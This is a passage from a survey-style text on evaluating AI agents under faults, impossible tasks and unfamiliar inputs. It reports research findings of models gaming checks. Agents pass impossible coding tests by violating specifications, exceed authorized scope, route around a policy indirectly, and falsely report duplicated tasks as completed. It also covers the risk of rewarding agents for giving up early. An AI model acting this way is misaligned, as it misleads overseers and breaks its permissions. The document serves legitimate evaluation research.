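*Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (Li, 2026), another single-author preprint, tests the models' own decisions. Li built six simulated services, such as billing and email, with a hidden record of every completed action, and instructed the agent in each task to do everything exactly once. When an action succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually looked up the result before trying again, so they repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs.

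The same models repeated the action in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way. They checked for its effect, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. When the network delivered one request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs. That fault produces no error message, so an agent can prevent the duplicate only by sending a key with the first attempt.

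Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the delayed case in general. If a request never arrived, an agent that always completes the task must eventually resend it. If the request is delayed for longer than the agent waits, the agent sees the same things up to that point, so it also resends the request and causes a duplicate. Waiting solves the problem only if the delay has a known limit. With simulated delays of up to two hours, an agent with a policy of waiting an hour before checking finished without duplicates in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Software that attached keys to every action reached 94%, and its average run took 1.5 minutes.

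Most of the services did not accept keys at first. When Li made them all accept keys and changed nothing else, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4% across four models. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

Before that change, all four models completed almost every task despite the faults, but only 59% to 79% of runs, depending on the model, finished without a duplicate. A completion score would not have shown these duplicates. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, since the customer still paid twice for a time. The agents' own reports were little help, because in 90% of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

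### Asking for help and staying within permissions

Li's agents could also ask a simulated operator, who knew what had happened and answered after 15 simulated minutes. When an action had no lookup, the strongest models asked the operator in 87% of runs where the action had taken effect or was about to. They caused duplicates in 13%, compared with 28–31% for similar actions that they could look up. A lookup that didn't show delayed requests was worse than none, because the agents trusted it and didn't ask the operator. Real colleagues may take longer to answer, and they can be wrong.

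Asking is also the right ending when an agent lacks permission to continue. In an example from *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark, a user tells the agent to send a confidential report to an outside consultant and says that management has approved it. The system shows no such approval. The better response is to check the approval and request authorization, because sending the report would finish the task but break the rules.

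Faults can create the same conflict. If the usual tool is down, an agent may be able to reach the result through access that nobody meant it to use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists unauthorized transactions, data loss and excessive access among the harmful actions the company tests for. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. These are the developer's own figures from a single test, but the 48% rate shows why a completion score needs a separate check on permissions.

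That check requires clear rules. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic on a customer-service test that its model formally failed because it helped the customer in a way the test's designers hadn't anticipated. The policy ruled out a direct change, but the model found an indirect route. Anthropic praised this as creative problem solving but acknowledged that in other contexts it could count as gaming the rules. The model stopped using the indirect route when the policy stated that it covered every route to the change.

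### Putting a price on each ending

To rank agents, an evaluator has to decide how bad each ending is. Suppose agent A is correct in 70% of runs, fabricates in 25% and stops truthfully in 5%. Agent B is correct in 60%, fabricates in 5% and stops truthfully in 35%. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a truthful stop 0 and a fabrication −*w*. Their average scores are

A: 0.70 − 0.25*w*  B: 0.60 − 0.05*w*.

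A and B are equal at *w* = 0.5, so B is better when the harm from a fabrication is more than half the value of a correct answer. If a correct sales total saves $20 of work and a wrong one costs $200 to fix, A loses $36 per run on average and B gains $2.

A truthful stop may also have a value, *s*. It can save a colleague some investigation, or it can hold up other work, which would make *s* negative. B is then better when

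0.30*s* + 0.20*w* > 0.10.

If a stop gets more than a third of the credit for a correct answer, B leads even when there is no penalty for fabrications. If each stop has a penalty of 0.2, B leads only when *w* is above 0.8.

The weights don't always change the ranking. In the RetryRealistic results, DeepSeek-V4 was correct more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 and fabricated less often, so it ranks higher under any weights, as long as a correct answer is worth more than a truthful stop and a truthful stop is worth more than a fabrication.

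Weights also affect what an unsure agent should do. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −*w* and a stop scores 0, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*w* on average. The agent should therefore give it only if *p* is greater than *w* ÷ (1 + *w*), which is about 33% when *w* is 0.5 and 91% when *w* is 10. A benchmark that counts only correct answers sets *w* to 0, so any guess that might be right scores better on average than stopping.

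Duplicate actions and breaches of permission need their own weights, which differ widely between users. A second $40 refund costs a shop at most $40, while a second deployment of faulty software could cost far more, and some companies would reject an agent for a single unauthorized payment. Evaluators can't choose one set of weights for everybody, but they can publish how many runs ended in each way and let readers apply their own.

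### Tasks that a fault has made impossible

If the only database with the sales figures is gone, the best an agent can do is say so and stop, or ask for help. ToolMaze gives credit for stopping in such cases, but many benchmarks contain no impossible tasks, so they can't show whether an agent would stop.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made coding tasks impossible by changing the automatic tests to contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and stop if they found such a conflict. An agent can then pass the tests only by breaking the specification or its instructions, so the researchers count every pass as a violation. On one set of tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed 54% and o3 passed 49%.

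The researchers then gave the agents a way to flag a task for a human, which ended the run at once. GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. GPT-5's rate also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 92% to 1% on a set of shorter programming problems.

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports violation rates on impossible coding tasks of 37.5% for that model and 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt that discouraged violations lowered the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. The effect of such a prompt may depend on the model. On impossible computer-use tasks, it cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

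An agent that tries in vain until its turns run out has the same low violation rate as one that stops and explains the conflict, so an evaluator also has to look at the final report to judge whether an agent ended well. These tasks are impossible because of contradictory tests, so they are only indirect evidence of what agents do when a tool breaks permanently.

Rewarding agents for stopping could teach them to give up early if all tasks count toward a single score. On a test with equal numbers of solvable and impossible tasks, an agent that always stops immediately would score 50%, while a far more useful agent that solves 80% of the solvable tasks but never stops on the impossible ones would score 40%.

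Evaluators can prevent this by mixing the two kinds of task and scoring them separately. The first agent then gets 0% on solvable tasks and 100% on impossible ones, and the second gets 80% and 0%. Zhong and colleagues made a similar comparison when they gave agents the option to flag a task. Performance on the original, solvable tasks dropped only a little, so the option made those agents give up on few tasks they could have solved. Li's models were not overcautious either, completing the task in 99% of runs where a request had never taken effect.

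Separate scores also let users weight the results by how common impossible tasks are in their own work. Suppose one agent solves 78% of solvable tasks and stops truthfully on 60% of impossible ones, while another manages 70% and 95%. If both kinds of success count equally, the second agent is better only when more than about 19% of tasks are impossible. A single combined score from a test in which half the tasks are impossible would favour the second agent, even for users who rarely meet an impossible task.

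The two kinds of task also have to look alike at the start, or agents could learn to recognise the impossible ones without investigating. The impossible tasks must also be truly impossible, or the evaluation penalizes an agent for finding a legitimate solution the designers missed. For the tasks based on real software projects, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test against both the known correct solution and the unchanged code. They discarded the task if either passed, which removed 8.8% of the tasks made with one method and 3.4% of those made with the other.

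## Out-of-distribution inputs: unfamiliar compared with what

An agent can also fail when all its tools work. For example, a shop's agent may get a refund request worded in a way the developers never tried, the shop may change its refund rules, or the shop may give the agent a kind of tool the model has never used. Researchers call all three cases out-of-distribution (OOD), though each needs a different remedy. It is often hard to tell whether an input is OOD for a model trained on much of the web.

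### Three ways a distribution can change

Let *x* be the input the agent receives and *y* the right response. The distribution of training examples has two parts: *p*(*x*), how often each input occurs, and *p*(*y* | *x*), which responses are right for a given input. Let *q* denote the same quantities when the agent is in use. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts from *p* to *q* by which part changes. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat categories that never occurred in training as a separate case.

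- **Covariate shift:** *q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*), but *q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*). A customer writes "get rid of that coat I ordered" where earlier customers wrote "cancel my order". The wording is new, and the right action is the same.
- **Concept shift:** *q*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *p*(*y* | *x*), even if *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*). The shop cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30, so the right answer to a request made after 40 days changes from yes to no.
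- **New categories:** some of the right responses never occurred in training. The shop adds a tool that sends updates over several days, and the model has only ever used tools that answer once.

Concept shift is the hardest of these for a system that receives only *x*, because the customer's message reads the same as it did before the rules changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and right answers. A developer can often get around this by putting the current refund policy in the prompt. The type of shift depends on what the agent is given, and here the input becomes the request plus the policy. The right response to that combination has not changed, so the concept shift becomes a covariate shift.

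The idea of new categories comes from image classification and fits agents less well. A classifier with ten output labels can't produce an eleventh, but a language model writes its tool calls as text, so it can at least attempt to call a new tool described in its context.

Researchers also disagree about what "OOD" covers. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some reserve it for new classes, and others include changes of style or context. A paper that reports good OOD performance may have tested only one of these kinds of input.

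### Coping, recognizing and declining

Performing well on an unfamiliar input, recognizing that it is unfamiliar, and declining the task or asking for help are three separate abilities, and none guarantees the others. An agent that reads the header of every table will cope with a renamed column without noticing that the name is new. Another may notice that a request is in an unusual dialect and still handle it well, in which case declining would be a mistake.

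Some unfamiliar inputs are impossible for an agent to handle. *GEM* (2025) studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, including cases where the agent is told to use a function that the app doesn't have. The agent has to recognize this before it acts. According to the paper, this is difficult because an agent's inputs are more complex than a classifier's, and because the boundary of what an agent can do moves as its capabilities change.

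Researchers usually test recognition separately, as a detection problem. A detector gives each input a score, based for example on the model's uncertainty or the input's distance from known examples, and flags inputs on one side of a threshold. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to mix held-out examples from the reference data with examples from another domain and measure how well the scores separate them.

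The most common measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. Suppose a detector scores three unfamiliar requests at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four familiar ones at 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The request at 0.9 scores higher than all four familiar ones, and the other two each score higher than three. The unfamiliar request therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, for an AUROC of about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

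AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working agent has to use a single threshold. If this detector flags scores of 0.4 or above, it catches all three unfamiliar requests but also flags one familiar request. If it flags only scores above 0.8, it raises no false alarms but catches only one of the three unfamiliar requests.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, but when such inputs are rare, most flags can be false, as with rare faults. If there are 400 familiar requests instead of four, with 100 at each of the same four scores, the AUROC is still 0.83, but at a threshold of 0.4, 100 of the detector's 103 flags are wrong. For this reason, *Epistemic Deep Learning* recommends the area under the precision-recall curve when OOD inputs are rare. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches.

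An AUROC also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chose. Mukhoti and colleagues cite an image model that scored about 96% at telling one set of everyday photographs from another, and over 99.5% when the second set contained house numbers. They call the choice of such pairs relatively arbitrary and say the scores aren't guaranteed to carry over to real use. They also built two kinds of harder test images, and leading detectors did worse on both. Some of these images looked different from the familiar ones but showed the same kinds of object, while others looked similar but showed something new.

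Few agent benchmarks score the third ability, but *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does. Its agents work in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools, and one group of tasks contains ambiguous, contradictory or impossible requests that should lead the agent to ask for clarification. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 57.9% of the ordinary multi-step tasks, and GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting completed 52.7%. On the tasks that called for clarification, Claude scored 24.2% and GPT-5 39.6%. These models date from 2025, and the two groups contain different tasks, but the reversal suggests that skill at carrying out requests is a poor predictor of knowing when to question them. The result is weak evidence about whether agents recognize unfamiliar inputs, because a familiar request can also be ambiguous.

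### Three possible references

The formal definitions assume that someone can inspect *p*(*x*), which is possible for a small classifier with a published training set. Most developers of commercial language models do not publish their training data, and *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) adds that these datasets are so large that it is hard to define what falls outside them.

Even with access to the training data, someone has to decide how different an input must be to count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that only the training examples are unambiguously in distribution, so anyone who builds an OOD test set has to make subjective choices.

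Language models also learn in stages, each with its own data. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) therefore defines an input as OOD for a given stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if its probability falls below a chosen threshold. An error message might be common on the web pages used for pretraining but absent from the later examples that taught the model to use tools. The paper calls a stage's data unobservable if no sample of it is available, which is usually the case for people who rent a model from its developer.

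"Unfamiliar" can mean unlike the training data, unlike the tests the developer ran, or unlike the inputs the agent has met in past use. An input that is unfamiliar in one of these senses is often familiar in another.

| Input | Unlike the training data? | Unlike the developer's tests? | Unlike past use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field renamed from "amount" to "sale_value" | Probably not, since both are ordinary names | Yes, if every test used "amount" | Yes, until the new name becomes routine |
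| A new game built from familiar parts | The parts are familiar and the combination is new | Yes, unless the tests included similar games | Yes, the first time |
| A refund request translated into Portuguese | No for pretraining, perhaps for tool use | Yes, if the tests were all in English | Depends on the customers |
| A question whose answer changed after training | The question is familiar and the answer is new | Yes, if the tests are older than the change | Not in its wording |

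An input can be familiar to the model and still cause a failure. For example, the renamed field could break an old agent script that adds up "amount".

For the new game, the important question is whether the agent can work out the rules by playing, which the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests. Asking whether the exact input occurred in training is almost pointless, since nearly every long prompt is a new combination of words.

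A model trained on a lot of Portuguese may handle a translated request easily, but a developer who tested only in English has no evidence that it will. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that performance can fall abruptly when the language changes or the text is full of specialist jargon. It also gives an example of concept shift, similar to the changed fact, in which a word that used to signal a complaint becomes slang for something good. A detector that looks for unusual inputs cannot catch either case, because only the right response has changed.

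A claim that an agent "handles OOD inputs" can't be checked until someone specifies what the inputs are being compared with. Teams can check the second and third references from their own records, but a mismatch with those records shows only that evidence is missing, since an input may be unlike every test and still be easy.

Some researchers study models whose training data they can check. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no typos, then tested it on stories with typos. The researchers can be fairly sure that the typos are new to the model, but it is far smaller than the models that run agents. *OODBench* (2026) estimates how much a set of unusual images overlaps with the training data of models whose data are public. It estimates with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least nine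 in ten of those models. Calling the images out-of-distribution for a closed model assumes that its training data are similar.

### New tests that are not new to the model

Even when the training data are public, a test built to be out-of-distribution may contain little that is new to the model. The clearest evidence comes from chemistry. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) created over 700 tests. For each test, they removed a whole group of materials from a database, trained models on the rest and tested them on the removed group. One test left out every material that contains magnesium.

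The models predicted formation energy, a measure of a material's stability. Accuracy was measured by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. A neural network scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out one element, and a much simpler model based on decision trees did so in 68%. Such scores are usually read as evidence that both models generalize well to elements left out of their training data.

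To see why, Li and colleagues examined the long list of numbers that the models use to represent each material. They projected these lists onto a plane and estimated how densely the training examples surrounded each test example. They call a test *statistically* OOD if some attribute is distributed differently from the training data, and *representationally* OOD if its examples lie outside the region that the training data cover. All their tests were statistically OOD, but most contained mainly examples that lay inside that region.

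| Left out of training | Share of test examples within the training data's coverage |
|---|---|
| Structures with five or more elements | 92% |
| Structures with magnesium | 76% |
| Structures with oxygen | 13% |
| Structures with hydrogen | 13% |

Even in the hard tests, predictions were good for examples that the training data covered. *R*² was above 0.9 for the few covered oxygen structures and close to 0 for the others. If the training data covers 92% of the structures with five or more elements, as in the first row, then the test on those structures mostly measures interpolation, though other researchers had presented success on them as an ability that emerges in large models.

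More training data also affected the two kinds of test differently. Larger training sets steadily reduced errors on the structures with five or more elements. But in the hydrogen test on the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million structures made the errors about five times as large. A developer who had run only the easy tests would have expected more data to help everywhere.

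The method has limits. The researchers chose the density threshold themselves, projecting onto a plane discards information, and density predicted errors only loosely. Coverage also depends on how each model represents its inputs, so a material may lie inside one model's coverage and outside another's. None of these models is an agent, but the same mistake is easy to make with agents. An evaluator might exclude all airline bookings from an agent's training and then test it on them, but if the training included hotel bookings with nearly the same steps, a good score would show little about how the agent handles new kinds of work.

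New training data can also make an old test familiar. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet's creators had told their annotators to leave out drawings and paintings, so the renditions were unfamiliar to a model trained on it. One standard model misclassified 7.9% of the photographs and 63.9% of the renditions. Pretraining on about ten times as many ImageNet images reduced the error rate on renditions only to 62.8%. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images could help, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not attribute this to better generalization, because Instagram contains renditions.

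Learning from similar examples is a legitimate way to improve, but the test can then no longer be called OOD. *Contamination* in the narrow sense, where the test items or their answers are in the training data, is worse because the model can succeed by remembering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns more generally that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet still fail when the goals or the form of interaction change.

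Contamination can also distort a comparison between clean and shifted scores. Suppose an agent can solve half of all tasks, whatever their wording, but has memorized the answers to a fifth of the original tasks. It scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% on the originals. If rewording the tasks stops it from recognizing the ones it memorized, it scores 50% on the new versions. An evaluator would report a ten-point loss from rewording, although rewording doesn't affect the agent's real ability. If the reworded tasks had also leaked, both scores would be 60%, and the agent would look perfectly robust.

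Writing new tasks after a model's training ends protects against memorized answers, but the tasks can still be of a kind that was in the training data, such as booking a flight.

### Changing the screen

Agent evaluators rarely know what data a model was trained on, so most start from a clean benchmark and change something in it. An input then counts as unfamiliar if it differs from the clean benchmark, regardless of what the model saw in training.

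Agents that work through a screen are an obvious subject for these tests because screens change often. *GUI-Robust* (2025) covers seven kinds of abnormal situation, but it uses recorded sessions with one approved path each, so it can't show whether an agent recovers after a wrong action. In *D-GARA* (2025), Chen, Zhao and colleagues let agents act in running Android apps and interrupted them with permission requests, battery warnings and update prompts.

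*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 207 website and phone tasks, each with and without a disturbance. The 42 kinds of disturbance included pop-ups, late-loading content, misleading labels and incoming calls. People first confirmed that they could still do a sample of the disturbed tasks. Seven agents then made three attempts at each task they were compatible with, under both conditions. Six used GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's computer-use agent, used Claude Opus 4.8.

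All seven agents did worse with the disturbances. The best web agent fell from 85.6% to 71.4% and the weakest from 31.3% to 17.9%. The two phone agents tied at 40.0% on the clean tasks but scored 25.7% and 8.6% on the disturbed ones. Since both used the same model, the gap suggests that the scaffold matters a great deal. But there were only 35 phone tasks, so the disturbed scores correspond to 9 tasks and 3 tasks.

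These scores probably understate the damage, because Wu and colleagues count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. Suppose a disturbance lowers an agent's chance of success on each attempt from 80% to 50%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts falls only from 99% to 88%, but users who let it try only once would see the full 30-point drop.

The agents also acted less safely in disturbed runs. The phone agent that did worst avoided unsafe actions in all of its clean runs but in only 54.3% of its disturbed ones. A success rate alone would not show this drop.

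Changes to the screen's appearance lowered success least, by 16.0% of the rate without disturbances, and changes in timing lowered it most, by 35.3%. Incoming calls and notifications caused failure in every task that had succeeded without them, but the 207 tasks included only about five for each of the 42 disturbances, so results for single disturbances are uncertain.

Whether a pop-up is out-of-distribution also depends on what it is compared with. Pop-ups are common on the web, and the training data of a model trained on millions of pages certainly includes descriptions of cookie banners. They are unfamiliar only compared with the clean benchmark. An agent that fails on a pop-up may understand it but click where a button was a moment ago, which is a problem of timing and control.

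Changing one thing at a time helps show what an agent is sensitive to. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) varies the page's appearance and the instruction's wording independently, so each failure can be attributed to one or the other. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) includes a test that changes a page's appearance and underlying code as soon as it loads but keeps the task, the data and the available functions the same. This comes close to a pure covariate shift. It should lower the performance of an agent that has learned a button's position or its name in the code, but not of one that reads the button's label.

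### Changing the request and the tools

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of noise to existing benchmarks. User noise makes the simulated customer vague, inconsistent, wordy or prone to changing the subject. Tool noise makes the tools fail or return incomplete, wrong, misleading or excessive data. Most tool noise is therefore a fault in the sense used so far, while user noise is closer to a test of unfamiliar inputs.

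The table gives average success over the 25 reported model configurations, which include several models both with and without extended reasoning. In both benchmarks, the agent uses tools while conversing with a simulated user.

| Benchmark | Original | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| VitaBench | 41% | 33% | 32% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. The difference was clear on τ²-bench, but on VitaBench the averages were almost the same, and a few models, including o3, did slightly worse with user noise than with tool noise. Noise also changed rankings. On τ²-bench, Qwen3-Max with reasoning scored 87% to o3's 70% without noise, but 56% to o3's 57% with tool noise.

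None of these results estimates the losses users would see in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues took the types of noise from logs of real interactions, so the types may be realistic. But they deliberately made the noise extreme by tuning the instructions for generating it to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent while keeping the task solvable.

Gaia2 also has a noise test, which adds random tool failures, changes to how tools must be called, and irrelevant events such as spam. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored best, at 35.4%, and most models scored below 20%. These figures don't show the effect of the noise, because Froger and colleagues do not report noise-free scores for the same 160 scenarios. The tasks that require adapting to events can't be the right baseline on their own, even though the paper's summary describes the noise tasks as disturbed versions of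 them, because Grok-4 scored 15.6% with noise and 4.4% on that group without it. If the 160 scenarios were drawn equally from the benchmark's five main task groups, the noise-free scores would be about 48% for GPT-5 and 16% for Grok-4. GPT-5 would then have lost roughly a quarter of its successes to noise, and Grok-4 almost none, although it had few to begin with.

The test also combines three kinds of change in one score. A failed call is a fault, a changed call format is an unfamiliar input, and spam is a distraction that the agent should ignore.

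Most of these disturbances are also temporary or artificial. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that robustness researchers have paid little attention to lasting differences between users, whose apps look different because of their history and personal content. A pop-up is gone once the agent closes it, but a user's rearranged menu stays rearranged, so an agent that remembers the arrangement could do better the next time.

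## Robustness and adaptation

Most of the tests described so far start every run from scratch, so an agent can't learn from having met the same change, such as a renamed column, in earlier runs. In real use, an agent may keep notes between runs, and a change in a tool may last for months. The agent can then do well by handling the change immediately or by learning to handle it over time, and a single average score can hide which of these happened.

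### Guaranteed scores and learning from experience

A *policy* is the rule that determines an agent's next action from what it has observed. Let *J*(π, *c*) be the average score of policy π when condition *c* holds, and let *C* be the set of conditions the designer wants to cover. A *robust policy* has the best guaranteed score over that set:

π_robust = arg max_π min_{*c* ∈ *C*} *J*(π, *c*).

In words, find the condition in which each policy does worst, then choose the policy whose worst score is highest.

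An *adaptive policy* chooses actions that depend on what experience has revealed about the condition. If *o* stands for an observation and *a* for an action, the action at step *t* is

*a*_t = π(*h*_t), where *h*_t = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*_{t−1}, *o*_t).

Two copies of an adaptive agent can receive the same request and act differently, because one of them has seen the usual tool fail.

A policy can be both robust and adaptive, because the formula for a robust policy sets a goal and the formula for an adaptive policy describes what information the policy uses. Suppose a company moves its sales figures to a new database. Either the old database or the new one now answers every query with an error, and the agent doesn't know which. An archive also gives the right total 70% of the time, whichever database is failing. The agent has to handle ten requests and can make one query for each.

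| Policy | Only the old database works | Only the new one works | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the old database | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always use the archive | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Use the old database, and switch to the new one for good after an error | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The policy that switches is adaptive, and over enough requests it also has the best guarantee. Because its first query fails, it guarantees (*n* − 1)/*n* over *n* requests, which is better than the archive only if *n* is at least four. This guarantee also depends on the failure being visible. If the dead database returned last month's figures instead of an error, the agent would never switch, and the guarantee would be zero however many requests it handled.

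### Where the line blurs

A retry coded into the scaffold also depends on history, since it happens only after an error. Any adaptive policy is a fixed rule that assigns an action to each possible history, so the formulas don't determine whether a particular mechanism counts as adaptation. Asking where the response came from and how long the experience affects behaviour helps.

| Mechanism | Where the response comes from | How long the experience matters |
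|---|---|---|
| Retry coded into the scaffold | A developer wrote it in advance | Until the call works or the retries run out |
| Learned fallback | Training put it into the model's weights | Until the run ends |
| Learning within the context | The model works it out from what is in the prompt | Until the run ends or the scaffold cuts the text |
| Memory kept between tasks | Notes or statistics from earlier tasks | Until someone deletes or replaces them |

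A coded retry and a learned fallback are closer to robustness than to adaptation, because the response existed before the fault occurred. Learning within the context can produce a response that nobody planned, as when an agent works out from three rejected calls that a server now expects dates in a different order. Benchmarks in the ARC series, which ask solvers to work out unfamiliar rules, use "skill acquisition" in a similarly narrow sense. *PotARCin* (2026) explains that the term means inferring a rule from the demonstrations within one task, not continued training.

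The model's weights stay fixed in all four cases while the agent is in use. A developer can therefore truthfully say that the model doesn't learn from its users, even though the agent's notes change its behaviour from week to week.

### Why good generalization can require adaptation

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns from rewards for its actions. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that an RL agent trained on many varied conditions often still needs to adapt to new ones, even when they come from the same source as the training conditions.

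In one thought experiment, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map. With only a few zoos to train in, the robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so training favours the map. But it may misread the map of a new zoo. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows works better in new zoos, even though it worked less well in every training zoo.

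The general argument runs as follows. A limited set of training data *D* is compatible with many possible environments *M*, and the agent can't tell which of them it will face. Its expected score in use is the average over those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is given the data:

expected score = E_{*M* ~ *P*(*M* | *D*)} [*J*_*M*(π)].

Once the agent starts acting, each result gives it information about which environment it is in. The policy with the highest expected score generally has to adapt by using that information.

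Ghosh and colleagues describe an agent that must label an image of clothing and keeps guessing until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. Standard training produces an agent that always guesses the label it rates most likely, so if that label is wrong, the agent repeats it forever. An agent that ruled out the labels it had already tried did better on new images, although both did equally well on the training images.

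Suppose the agent assigns a new image a 60% probability of being a shirt, 30% a coat and 10% a dress, and can guess up to 20 times. Always guessing "shirt" loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average. Guessing the labels in order from most to least likely loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points. If the agent has no memory of its earlier guesses, its best strategy is to choose each label at random in proportion to the square root of its probability, which loses about 1.7 points.

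The best policy may also take actions that would be a waste in every possible environment if the agent knew which one it was in. In the database example, suppose the agent could check a status page before its first query. Checking might be right because the agent doesn't know which database works, even though it would never need the page if it did.

However, an agent has nothing to gain from adapting if one policy is the best in every environment that the training data allow. Reading the header of every sales table may come close to such a policy, since it takes little effort and works whatever the column is called. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be the best in many of the possible environments and still generalize badly.

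Their larger experiment supports a narrower claim than the theory. They trained four linked policies on overlapping sets of game levels and combined them. On unseen levels, the combined policy beat a standard method in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. It chooses each action from the current screen alone and does not learn during a game. It accounts for uncertainty by keeping more actions possible, so the result shows the benefit of doing that, not of adaptation. The theory also assumes that the designer's beliefs about possible environments are right, but a supplier can change a tool in a way that nobody considered.

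### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a supplier changes the interface of a tool, and an evaluator then tests two agents on ten blocks of tasks.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Agent B | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |

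An *adaptation curve* plots these scores over time. Describing one requires three measures, the first of which uses a score from before the change. Suppose that score was 80% for both agents.

- The *initial drop* is the loss in the first block, which is 10 points for A and 40 for B.
- The *time to regain a set level* is the number of blocks until the score reaches that level and stays there. B needs four blocks to reach 70% and five to reach 80%. A is at 70% from the start and never reaches 80%.
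- The *final level* is the score once the curve has flattened, 70% for A and 80% for B.

Which agent is more useful depends on how long the new interface lasts. After *n* blocks (for *n* of at least 4), B's average is 80 − 100/*n* percent, so the two agents tied only because the test stopped at ten blocks. If the supplier changes the interface every five blocks and B has to start again each time, B averages 60% and A is better. If each version lasts for twenty blocks, B averages 75%.

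B's rising scores don't prove that it adapted. The later tasks may have been easier, or the supplier may have been repairing the interface. To find out, the evaluator can run the same blocks again and erase B's experience between them by deleting its notes and conversation history, clearing any statistics in the scaffold, and restoring any weights or code it has changed. If B learned from experience, it should now score about 40% in every block. If its scores still climb from 40% to 80%, something else must explain the rise.

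A's scores should stay at 70% with or without the erasure, but A might still adapt by learning the new interface on the first task of each block and using what it learned on the rest. To detect this, the evaluator would have to erase A's experience after every task. Even then, A could be learning within each task, for example by reading the error from its first call and correcting the second.

An agent may also improve through practice at the tasks. To measure this, the evaluator can also run both versions, with experience kept and with experience erased, on the old interface. If keeping experience raises B's final score by 5 points on the old interface and by 40 on the new one, about 35 of the 40 points come from learning about the change.

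Small blocks can produce convincing curves by chance. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its scores on blocks of 20 tasks typically vary by about 11 points either way, which is more than each of B's steps. With 100 tasks per block, the variation is about 5 points.

### Unannounced changes in Monopoly

DARPA, the American defence research agency, set up the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme to test how AI systems handle changes they have not been told about. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes how some teams created the changes and others built agents that had to detect, characterize and accommodate them.

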